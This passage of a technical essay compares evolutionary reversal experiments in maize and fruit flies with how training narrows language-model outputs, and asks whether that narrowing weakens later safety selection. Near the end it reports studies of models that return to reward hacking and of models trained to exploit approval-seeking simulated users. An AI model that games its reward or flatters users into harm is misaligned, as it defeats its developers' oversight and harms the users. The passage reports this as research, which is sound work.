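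A reversal can therefore fail for reasons other than low variation. For example, selection can stop before a trait has returned to its earlier level. Likewise, a safety filter exerts almost no further selection once nearly all of a language model's answers pass it, even if the model's other traits have not returned to what they were.

*Beyond fixation* (Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on ten fruit fly populations that had lost much more variation. These populations had reproduced every 10 days for about 650 to 1,200 generations, which had apparently removed almost all variation from parts of the genome. When the researchers switched the flies to a 28-day cycle, their death rates at each age became indistinguishable from those of long-established 28-day populations within about 51 generations, and genetic diversity rose again across the genome.

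Some of the gene versions that increased had seemed to be absent at the start. The researchers had first sequenced about 90 copies of each site in the genome, and 90 random copies will miss a version with a frequency of 1.1% about 37% of the time. When they sequenced one population about eight times more deeply, they confirmed rare versions at 24,004 of the 214,247 sites that had appeared to have only one version. About 6% of the sites that responded to the switch had appeared to have only one version in all ten populations, and the versions that had seemed absent there reached an average frequency of 25% by generation 65. But most of the response came from versions that were already easy to detect.

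Arnold and colleagues argue that chance should have eliminated such rare versions long ago, so some form of natural selection must have preserved them. They suggest that versions harmful to early reproduction help the flies in other ways, but they have not established this. They found that the switched populations ended up genetically like the long-established ones, but their test ignored differences in frequency smaller than 30 percentage points.

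### The part played by mating

All these maize and fly populations reproduce sexually, and at least some of the reversals depended on mating. When breeders first began selecting the high-protein maize line for low protein, its ears had not overlapped in protein content with those of the low-protein line for over 20 generations. The lowest-protein ears they could find in the high-protein line averaged 16.6% protein. The reversed line later fell to around 5%, lower than any ear available at the start, because mating could combine low-protein gene versions from different plants.

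Without new mutations, selection among exact copies of the original plants could never have gone below the lowest of them. Teotónio and Rose also note that experiments on microbes, many of which reproduce asexually, have had mixed results on whether evolution is reversible. A language model that only copied its selected outputs, without the reshuffling or noise that imperfect learning can add, would likewise be unable to go beyond the range of its original outputs.

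## Which lost behaviors can be recovered

A behavior that has disappeared from a language model's answers can be rare, hidden or absent. A rare behavior would still appear in ordinary sampling given enough tries, much as deeper sequencing found some fruit fly gene versions that researchers had thought were lost. A hidden behavior appears only under a different prompt or temperature. An absent behavior doesn't appear under any prompt or temperature, so developers can recover it only by adding something from outside the current weights, usually new training data. A filter can select a rare behavior immediately and a hidden one once developers change how they sample, but it can't select an absent one.

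### Testing for each state

If a behavior has frequency q, the chance that n answers all lack it is (1 − q)^n, or roughly e^(−qn). This falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. Developers therefore need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000. If the behavior doesn't appear in those answers, they can conclude only that its frequency is probably below one in 1,000 for the prompts and settings they used.

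Grading errors can far outnumber real examples of a rare behavior. If the behavior appears in one of every 10,000 answers, the test needs 30,000 answers, of which about three will show it. An automatic grader that wrongly flags 1% of answers will flag about 300 that don't, so someone has to read the flagged answers.

A behavior that has become rare may not return by itself. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated GRPO on a toy model with 300 possible responses, including two groups of equally rewarded correct ones. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare that the model produced a response from it less than once per update on average. Only 2.6% of those groups rose back above that level in the next 200 updates.

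Corrective selection should do better, because it would reward the rare behavior more than the common one. If only one answer in a group of eight shows the behavior and only that answer earns a reward, its advantage is about +2.6, which strongly reinforces it. But a behavior that occurs in one of every 1,000 answers appears in fewer than 1% of such groups.

Developers test for a hidden behavior by repeating the 3/q samples under each changed condition. If q is one in 1,000, testing ten prompts at two temperatures would take 60,000 answers. If the behavior appears, they can train the model to give those answers to the ordinary prompt. Developers who already have an example can instead calculate its probability from the weights, which takes much less compute than sampling but tests only one wording. Li and colleagues count a solution as forgotten if training has cut the probability of its full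 text at least tenfold.

No test can prove that a behavior is absent, but developers can treat it as absent if neither sampling test finds it at the lowest frequency they could use. They can then run the same tests on an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. If the behavior appears there, they can recover it from the old weights or old outputs, and otherwise they need another source.

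Low entropy alone does not show that a behavior is absent. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes programming models whose outputs collapsed after training on rewards computed from their own confidence, and which were then trained with GRPO. In one comparison, a model that started GRPO with an entropy of 0.13 reached 14.2% accuracy, while one that started at about 0.8 reached 14.6%. But after the most extreme collapse, GRPO could not restore useful exploration.

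### Raising the temperature

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, a temperature of 2 raises the rarer one to about 3%. Raising the temperature can therefore make a rare behavior common enough to select, and can reveal some hidden behaviors.

Raising the sampling temperature makes errors more likely as well as rare behaviors. If a model gave one token a probability of 99.9% and spread the other 0.1% evenly over 100,000 unsuitable tokens, a temperature of 2 would raise the unsuitable tokens' combined probability to 91%. Truncation prevents this by excluding improbable tokens, but it may exclude the rare behaviors too.

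Higher temperatures help less once training has narrowed a model. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, had Qwen3-8B play variants of tic-tac-toe before and after fine-tuning on one best move per position. They measured the entropy of complete games:

| Change in temperature | Entropy gained before fine-tuning | Entropy gained after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.088 |
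| 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.481 | 0.059 |

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports a similar failure in two models fine-tuned on people's survey answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the spread of the models' answers by at most 0.03 on the paper's scale, with 10,000 samples at each setting. The researchers did not test temperatures above 1.

Much higher temperatures can help with programming. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model sampled at a temperature of 2.6 solved 91.0% of problems at least once in 100 attempts. A version fine-tuned to give varied answers scored five points higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned version's correct programs also differed more in structure, scoring 0.264 against 0.175, and no temperature made the original model's programs as varied. The original model's success rate fell steeply near a temperature of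 3.

Like mutation, a higher sampling temperature adds variation without regard to whether it is useful. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next model inherits the new variation only if developers train on the resulting answers.

### Varying the prompt

Varying prompts can reach hidden behaviors with less risk of nonsense than raising the temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model reason in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at a temperature of 2.

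In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times in succession, without retraining. Alternating between prompts produced more distinct sentences than using one prompt, but some sentences still recurred.

Choosing prompts by score can itself narrow behavior. Sha and colleagues used an automatic optimizer to find a prompt that made the original Qwen3-8B play better. With that prompt, the model's playing strength improved modestly, but the number of distinct games it played against a simple rule-based opponent fell from 96 to 6 out of 200.

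### Returning to earlier weights

Developers can restore everything an earlier checkpoint could do by going back to it, much as maize breeders replant stored seed. They then lose whatever later training achieved. Averaging the two sets of weights may preserve more of both:

w_new = δ·w_early + (1 − δ)·w_late

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on mathematics. First-try accuracy kept rising, but pass@k for larger k soon began to fall. Averaging the weights of the latest checkpoint equally with those of one from early in fine-tuning almost completely restored pass@k and also raised first-try accuracy. Reinforcement learning then reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than from either checkpoint alone.

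Their analysis suggests why averaging worked better than a higher temperature. For two attempts per problem,

pass@2 = 1 − (average error rate)² − (variance of the error rate across problems)

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, its pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts is correct, is 75%. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@2 of only 50%, because its error rate has a variance of 0.25 across problems. Raising the temperature reduced the variance but increased the average error, while averaging the weights reduced both.

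Restoring only some layers can work better than averaging all of them. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored a continuous block of layers in each of three chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to its weights from before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They chose the block using a simple task in which the models picked random digits and letters. In creative writing, restoring the block raised diversity by 42.5% on average and lowered quality by 2.1%, while averaging all the weights raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. Restoring the first layers had little effect on answers to open-ended questions, and restoring the last ones made one model much less accurate.

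Restoring old weights can recover behaviors that an earlier model had and the current one lacks. It may also bring back behaviors that developers removed on purpose. Zhang, Wang and Soh tested creative writing, question answering and reasoning, so their results don't show whether restoring layers weakened safety training.

Weight averaging mixes material from two parent models, as genetic recombination does, but it blends the parents' values for each weight, whereas offspring inherit whole gene versions. Layer restoration is closer to recombination because each layer comes intact from one parent, like a segment of a chromosome. But both methods produce a single model, while mating produces many different offspring for selection to act on.

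The averaged models must also be closely related. *Losing the name before the box* (2026), a study of object detectors, attributes the success of averaging to a fine-tuned model staying in the same region of low error as its ancestor, with no barrier of higher error between them. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports that averaging two separately pretrained language models produced models that failed at basic language tasks, even though the original two had the same architecture.

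### Adding outputs from other models

Training on another model's outputs can restore a lost behavior if the other model still has it. This is similar to migration, in which newcomers bring back gene versions that a population has lost.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested full exchange between models over ten rounds. They made up to 16 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each on a different part of a set of Wikipedia articles. After every round, they pooled and shuffled all the outputs and divided them equally among the copies. They measured how well the models predicted human-written text.

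A single model did best over the first few rounds but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, groups of four models had the best average. Groups of 16 began with the worst predictions, because each model had little data, but improved in later rounds. With a larger model, the best group size after ten rounds rose from four to 16.

Replacing 10% of the model-written text with original text each round mainly helped the single model. A sampling temperature of 2 considerably harmed the larger groups. None of these tests tracked a particular lost behavior, so they show that exchange slows general deterioration but not that it restores a given trait.

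Outside solutions can also widen the range of problems that a model solves. In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning on a model's own answers left pass@32 unchanged or lower. A method that combined expert solutions with the model's own exploration raised pass@32 by an average of 9.2%. Methods that imitated the experts more closely produced smaller gains. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may assign outside solutions such low probability that it learns little from them.

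### Keeping earlier data

Xie and Hu report that researchers generally consider model collapse irreversible. This is reasonable when only the latest outputs of a model lineage are available, but developers can keep earlier outputs.

Before training a model, Li and colleagues sampled 128 of its answers to each mathematics problem, discarded the wrong ones and stored up to three dissimilar solutions. During GRPO, they trained on a stored solution only when the model had become less likely to produce it than at the start. The table gives average results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the share of unique equations across eight answers.

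| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Unique equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 44.2 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 0.44 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| GRPO with selective replay | 24.9 | 46.9 | 0.48 |
| GRPO with a variety bonus | 5.3 | 18.9 | 0.99 |

Selective replay recovered over half of the variety that GRPO removed, with no loss of accuracy. Constant replay of the stored solutions limited the model's improvement. By the tenfold measure, selective replay reduced forgetting to between 0 and 4% of the starting model's correct solutions, including solutions to new problems. Li and colleagues note that replay can't directly restore a kind of reasoning missing from the stored solutions.

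Developers can also accumulate data, adding each round's outputs to the training set without discarding anything. Robert and Qader cite a result that errors stay bounded when model-written data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. If every round adds as much data as the original set contained, the original data make up one tenth of the training set after nine rounds. A behavior found in 2% of the original data and in none of the later outputs would then make up 0.2% of the training set. Accumulation therefore slows the loss of a behavior but still lets it become rare. It also increases the cost of training, as Cai, Wang and colleagues point out in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*.

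### More variety without the lost behavior

A remedy can make answers more varied without restoring the behavior developers want. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the variety bonus made nearly every equation unique, but accuracy fell to a quarter of its starting level. The same bonus caused no such drop in a model three times as large, so the outcome is hard to predict.

A model's text may have the same amount of variety as real data but the wrong kind. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 gave a model's text the same entropy as its training data. But the text resembled the real data less closely, and an independent language model assigned it a lower probability than the real continuations.

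Many remedies also rely on data that lacks the behaviors the original filter removed. Neither a store of correct solutions nor a set of expert solutions chosen for correctness will contain "I don't know." Training on either could restore several ways of solving a problem yet leave a model that never admits uncertainty. An early checkpoint or unfiltered human text might supply such admissions, but only if the checkpoint produced them or the text includes them.

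The behavior must also return on the right prompts. A model that says "I'm not sure" in a random 5% of its answers has more variation than one that never says it, but users can't use the phrase to decide which answers to doubt. After applying a remedy, developers would need to repeat the 3/q test for the behavior itself, with separate counts for questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

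## The argument that narrowing weakens later safety selection

One argument predicts that earlier rounds of self-filtering will make a later correction, such as selecting for answers that admit uncertainty, less effective. It has four premises:

- Selection changes a trait only to the extent that heritable variation in the trait goes along with the filter's score.
- Repeated self-filtering reduces that variation.
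- The later correction uses only outputs that the model itself samples.
- Nothing restores the variation in between.

If all four premises are true, a given safety filter will change the narrowed model less than it would have changed the original. The premise that selection needs variation is close to a mathematical fact, since a trait's response to a filter equals its covariance with the filter's weights. Whether the other three hold depends on which traits the earlier filter affected and what developers are willing to pay for.

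### When safe answers are rare

Let p be the probability that a sampled answer is safe, and suppose that safe answers earn a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0. GRPO samples a group of g answers to each prompt. If a share r of the group is safe, the variance of the group's rewards is r(1 − r). Over many groups, r averages p and r² averages p² + p(1 − p)/g, so the expected variance is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

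Aphale and Liu (2026) prove this formula in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* and use it to explain why some models learn badly from reinforcement learning. With groups of eight, the expected variance falls 25-fold, from 0.22 when half of the answers are safe to 0.009 when 1% are.

Most of the drop comes from groups in which every answer is unsafe, which leaves nothing to compare. If each answer is safe with probability p = 0.01, all eight answers in a group are unsafe with probability 0.99^8, or about 0.92, and every advantage in that group is then zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while this happens, so developers may not notice it. Aphale and Liu calculate that more than half of all groups contain only one kind of answer once p falls below 0.159 for groups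 of four, 0.083 for groups of eight and 0.021 for groups of 32.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had earlier proved a more general result that covers any bounded reward. For a given prompt, the expected gradient (the direction and size of the push on the model's weights) has a length of at most

6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output, γ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The limit applies however far the average reward is from its maximum. Razin and colleagues expect trouble when developers try to reverse an existing behavior, because the model then gives nearly all its probability to outputs with about the same low reward.

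They found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets. In one of these, the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, prompts with more varied rewards at the start also changed more under reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers and doesn't depend on what the model samples.

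Low variance weakens some kinds of selection less than others. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are safe and rejection sampling keeps only those. If the model learned to copy the kept answers perfectly, the safe share would rise to 100% in one round. Such a strict filter makes up for the low variance because discarding 99% of the answers gives each remaining one 100 times its original weight. Real models achieve only part of this increase, and developers must sample and grade about 100 answers for each one they keep. With this kind of filter, narrowing matters mainly when safe answers are too rare to collect.

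### Does earlier filtering remove variation in safety?

Many experiments have found that training narrows a model's wording, its strategies or the spread of its rewards. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) found that nearly every prompt gave a usable comparison early in training, but that the share of prompts whose answers all earned the same reward then grew. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy fell faster and test accuracy was generally worse when the model was updated several times on the same batch of samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also takes many training steps on one batch, so it may narrow a model for the same reason.

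The argument holds only if filtering reduces variation in the safety trait itself. This happens with admissions of doubt, which a filter for correct answers removes. If a trait is unrelated to the filter's score, only chance reduces its variation. Filtering can even increase a trait's variation. Suppose 95% of a model's answers handle a request safely, and selection for something else lowers this to 60%. The variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.24, so the model becomes less safe but easier to change by selection. Similarly, maize lines that breeders had selected in one direction for decades often responded when the breeders reversed direction.

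*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) tested two filters over six rounds of training on Llama-3.1-8B. In each round, the model wrote 80 long articles on a fixed list of 40 topics, then trained on half of them, continuing from its current weights. An entropy filter kept the articles the model was least certain about while writing. A phrase-variety filter used only the text, measuring at each word how long a stretch of the following text had already appeared in the article. A comparison run kept articles at random.

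The standard deviation of the entropy scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13 after one round. If scores follow a normal curve, keeping the top half raises their average by 0.8 standard deviations, which would be about 1.7 at the start but only 0.1 one round later. Mitchell describes the filter from then on as close to random selection. After six rounds, the entropy filter's articles were not significantly more varied than the random lineage's. The phrase-variety filter kept working, and its articles had 42% more distinct three-word sequences than the random lineage's, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition.

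The entropy filter's scores were also a poor measure of phrase variety from the start. They mostly reflected how familiar the model was with a topic and barely differed between articles on the same topic. Among the original model's articles, the correlation between entropy and phrase variety was 0.18, not significantly different from zero. Selecting for entropy would therefore have done little for phrase variety even if the scores had stayed spread out.

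Mitchell's result only partly supports the argument. Variation in entropy scores collapsed just as far in the lineage that kept articles at random, so the loss came from retraining rather than from the filter. The lineage also kept enough variation in phrasing for selection to act on after losing nearly all its variation in entropy. A developer therefore can't tell from one score whether a safety trait still varies.

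A filter that targets the right trait may still fail. When Mitchell filtered out the articles with the most repeated four-word sequences, the final articles were no less repetitive than those from the lineage with random selection. Even the phrase-variety filter only slowed the decline, and it didn't protect general ability. Accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test fell from 73% to about 65% whether articles were selected by the entropy filter, by the phrase-variety filter or at random.

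### A narrowed model that learned less

Aphale and Liu narrowed models by different amounts and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on solutions to 5,000 programming problems, saving copies after 1 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each copy on unseen problems for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. They repeated the procedure with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and ran everything three times. In the table, entropy is measured only where an answer begins, and the other figures are percentages. The last column comes from a second evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

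| Model | Passes through data | Entropy before GRPO | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | pass@10, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 | 66.3 → 59.7 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 | 66.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 → 59.4 |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 | 67.5 → 56.6 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 | 70.0 → 55.3 |
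| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1 | 86.1 | 83.8 → 84.1 |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3 | 88.8 | 85.4 → 87.5 |

The Qwen copy with the longest fine-tuning had the best pass@1 before GRPO and the worst peak afterward. Developers commonly choose the copy with the highest initial accuracy, which here would have been the one that improved least during GRPO. Before GRPO, every Qwen copy, including the narrowest, could still solve between 89.7% and 93.2% of the problems within 64 attempts (pass@64).

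DeepSeek's entropy also fell by more than half during fine-tuning, but every copy still improved slightly under GRPO. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to how often each model answered correctly. Most groups of eight answers are uniform when pass@1 is below 8.3%, and DeepSeek's pass@1 was always at least four times that threshold. Qwen's most heavily fine-tuned copy also started above it, at 18.7%, but in one run its pass@1 fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200, when 85% of groups would have given no signal.

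This is a better explanation of why the Qwen copy failed to recover than of why its accuracy fell. By the variance formula, the copy with the longest fine-tuning starts with more reward variance than the one with the shortest, 0.133 against 0.112. But the formula applies to one prompt at a time, and an average over prompts can hide a split between problems the model always solves and problems it never solves. The high pass@64 rules out a complete split, but the model could still solve some problems almost always and others only rarely.

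The size of the effect is also uncertain. The gap between Qwen's shortest and longest fine-tuning was 32.5 points in peak pass@10 but only 4.4 points after GRPO in the second evaluation, where the copy fine-tuned for 1.9 passes did best. The number of samples can't explain why the gaps differ, because both evaluations used an estimate of pass@10 that is correct on average for any number of samples.

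The experiment has two other limitations as evidence about safety. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the reasoning in the fine-tuning data, so the narrowing didn't come from self-filtering. Both stages trained the model to write correct programs, whereas corrective selection would reward behavior that the earlier training had ignored or discouraged.

### Drawing more samples

A developer might accept all four premises but reject the conclusion, because it assumes that the number of samples stays the same after the narrowing. On this view, a rare behavior only requires more samples. At p = 0.01, a group of 69 answers contains a safe one about half the time, and a group of 512 contains one 99% of the time. A group of 512 requires 64 times as many answers per prompt as a group of eight. If only one answer in 10,000 is safe, even a group of 512 contains one only 5% of the time.

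Aphale and Liu argue that larger groups alone can't restore a collapsed model, because doubling the group size only halves the threshold. Their formula suggests a less pessimistic conclusion, since at 2.0%, the lowest accuracy they report, a group of 35 would contain a correct answer about half the time. Their experiments used only groups of eight.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) raised the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 512 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. After 174 hours on 64 GPUs, the model's mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and its programming score from 52.0 to 54.2. Training with 16 answers per prompt for 134 hours raised the scores only to 62.0 and 52.7.

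Those gains are small for the computing power involved. When Liu and colleagues gave both methods equal computing time, the larger groups were ahead by an average of 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 problems. On some benchmarks neither method improved results consistently, and the researchers suggest that even 512 answers may be too few for the harder problems. But the larger groups needed less extra computing than the number of answers implies. GPUs generated answers about twice as fast in large groups, and the share of answers that came from groups with mixed results rose from 41% to 62%.

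A model can answer some prompts 512 times and get every answer right or every answer wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 such mathematics problems. On these problems, the penalty for moving away from the starting model dominated the updates, so training mostly kept the model close to where it started.

Increasing the group size also doesn't restore variation. In work by He and colleagues, larger groups had only minor effects on how entropy changed during training. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls the approach expensive and often impractical at scale. It may be even less practical for safety, because a short program can check an arithmetic answer, but judging whether a response is safe usually takes another model or a person.

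### Rescaling the scores

Another reply is that the response need not shrink along with the variation, because developers can magnify small differences in score. GRPO already does this by dividing by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with very large groups this division makes training maximize 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is here the probability of a safe answer. The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5. A small increase in p therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt where 1% of answers are safe as on one where half are.

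Rescaling is much less effective in small groups, because a group without a safe answer has no differences to magnify. The table shows the average push on a single number in the model, assuming that this number alone sets the odds of a safe answer.

| Method | Push when p = 50% | Push when p = 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8, no rescaling | 0.219 | 0.0087 | 25 |
| Groups of 8, rescaled | 0.464 | 0.026 | 18 |
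| Very large groups, no rescaling | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 25 |
| Very large groups, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.0995 | 5 |

With groups of eight, rescaling narrows the gap between the rare and the common behavior only from 25-fold to 18-fold. Larger groups without rescaling don't narrow it at all. Combining larger groups with rescaling reduces it to fivefold.

Razin and colleagues calculated exact gradients for small classification models, which is equivalent to drawing unlimited samples. Without rescaling for each input, reinforcement learning was still extremely slow on inputs whose likely answers all earned the same low reward.

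Rescaling also magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose the true safety of eight answers varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the grader adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Only about 6% of the variance in the scores then comes from real differences in safety. Rescaling makes the training update as strong as in a group with large differences, but most of that update reinforces random grading errors. In breeding terms, rescaling compensates for low variation but doesn't make selection more accurate.

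*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a learned reward model that gives noisy scores. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the trained model's answers, but it made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) likewise found little effect on school arithmetic with a model of about one billion parameters. Dropping both the division and a correction for answer length raised accuracy by 0.3 points in one run and 1.8 in another, about as much as results differed between runs. A safety grader is probably noisier than an arithmetic checker, so the division may be least reliable where a developer needs it for safety.

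### Training on outside examples

Developers can also train the model on safe answers that it didn't sample, whereas the argument assumes that the correction uses only the model's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on such answers avoids the problem of low variance because it can strengthen an answer that the model almost never gives. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is again the standard deviation of the reward. The time supervised fine-tuning needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ. If safe answers fall from 50% to 1%, 1/σ² rises 25-fold and the logarithm of 1/σ rises about threefold.

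The same researchers found that reinforcement learning can work well after supervised fine-tuning on only a few examples. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when it followed supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with examples for only 1% of the prompts, and for 40% of the usual number of steps, preserved 96% of the final reward. The models were small by current standards, and the rewards measured text quality, not safety.

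Someone must supply the examples, and the model may learn their flaws. Too much training on them can also narrow the model's outputs, which is the problem the training is meant to solve. Aphale and Liu narrowed their Qwen model by training it for too long on another model's answers. Developers who use examples to make a safe behavior common enough to select would therefore do better to stop early and check whether the model still gives varied answers.

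### Raising entropy

The argument assumes that nothing restores the variation, but that depends partly on developers, who can return to earlier weights or mix in older data. Just raising entropy is easier, but it often fails. Aphale and Liu retrained their narrowest Qwen copy with label smoothing, which teaches a model to leave a little probability on every token. Its pass@1 before GRPO rose from 18.7% to 60.0%, but its pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%, the lowest peak of any copy.

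The paper's explanation is that smoothing spreads probability over useless tokens as well as useful ones, but this doesn't fully account for the result. A model that is right 60% of the time should produce groups containing both right and wrong answers on many prompts, so the variance formula predicts that it will learn well. The result comes from a single run, but it suggests that something besides reward variance determined how well these models learned.

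Razin and colleagues also tried higher temperatures and entropy bonuses, but on NarrativeQA every setting gave a lower training reward than the default. A study by He and colleagues had more success by preventing the loss of entropy. They adjusted an entropy bonus throughout training to keep entropy from falling below a target, and test accuracy kept improving. But they trained larger and newer models on mathematics and programming, so the two studies don't show that the timing made the difference.

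### Tests on safety traits

Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument on a safety trait. Researchers could test it directly by narrowing one of two copies of a model through repeated training on its own correct answers, then applying the same safety selection to both copies and comparing their responses.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, come closest. They used GRPO to make reasoning models respond safely to harmful requests, and in preliminary runs all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups. Their overall measure, average safety error, combines the share of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the share of harmless requests refused on a fourth. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO lowered this error only from 19.6% to 15.5%. Three methods other researchers had designed to handle uniform groups did slightly worse,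 at 16.1% to 16.5%.

On the most difficult prompts, the model's unsafe answers also became more varied in meaning as training went on. Chen and colleagues trace this to the entropy bonus, which, as in template collapse, keeps acting on prompts whose answers all earn the same reward. If λ_H and λ_KL are the strengths of the bonus and of the penalty for leaving the starting model, the best distribution over the unsafe answers is

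π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

and π_ref is the starting model. The researchers set both strengths to 1, so α is 0.5. Two unsafe answers with shares of 80% and 20% would move to 67% and 33%. Entropy rises, but the model is no safer.

Chen and colleagues then added supervised training on a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt. The share of safe answers among the model's samples rose from 24% to 50%, and average safety error fell from 5.2% to 2.4%. Both error rates are well below ordinary GRPO's because these runs also trained only on the answers in each group that differed most in reward. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.2% to 14.4%. The researchers reduced these refusals to 1.2% by rewarding helpfulness on harmless prompts and penalizing departures from the original model's behavior on them.

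The reference answers may have mattered less than the rise from 24% to 50% suggests. With the two measures against over-refusal, half of the samples were safe even without reference answers. Adding the references lowered the error from 4.7% to 1.9%. The references came from the dataset of ThinkSafe, an earlier method that its developers describe as self-generated safety alignment. Some of the safe behavior may therefore have been present in the models but hidden. The experiment also can't show whether narrowing caused the uniform groups, because the models may never have learned to respond safely to those prompts.

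*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) examined reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Two small models solved problems legitimately for a while during training, then returned to hacking. The researchers suspected that legitimate successes had been too scarce, so they limited how many correct answers could influence each update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 made both models return to hacking sooner. On easier problems, where correct answers were more common, one model never returned to hacking, although the other did. Successes were scarce in this study because of the limit and the difficulty of the problems, not because of earlier filtering. But a narrowed model that rarely solved problems honestly would give its developers just as few successes to reward.

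## The arguments that narrowing protects safe behavior or makes correction easier

Narrowing can hold back a safety correction by leaving too few useful samples, but the same shortage can also hold back training that would make a model worse. If a model almost never gives harmful answers, a badly designed reward has few of them to reinforce, so narrowing might help prevent harm. It might also help developers correct a fault the model already has, by keeping differences in quality from outweighing differences in safety or by making the fault easier to find. Prevention and correction need separate evidence, because narrowing that protects a model from harmful training may also make its existing faults hard to correct.

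### Harm that the model never samples

The argument that narrowing protects safe behavior has three premises:

- The model almost never produces the harmful behavior.
- Later training uses only the model's own samples.
- Training can reinforce only behaviors that appear in those samples.

If all three hold, even a reward that favors harm can't make it more common.

Narrowing can delay the reinforcement of a rare harmful behavior, but it doesn't rule it out. The longer the training run, the rarer the behavior must be to avoid being sampled. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and developers use GRPO with groups of eight. Only about 0.8% of groups will contain a harmful answer, but a run that samples 100,000 answers will still include about 100 of them. If the reward favors a harmful answer over the other seven in its group, training will strongly reinforce it.

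In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested how well safe behavior survives a reward that favors harm. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of five. Another language model played the user and rated how pleasing each answer was. Half of the simulated users were easy to exploit because they wanted approval for something harmful or agreement with their politics. The other half preferred careful or balanced answers. A model could also please the exploitable users safely, for example by using a warmer tone.

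The researchers scored harm as the largest gap during training between how harmfully a model behaved toward the exploitable users and how harmfully it behaved toward the others. The table shows how this gap related to model size in the three environments. The last column gives rank correlations, and a positive value means larger models became more harmful.

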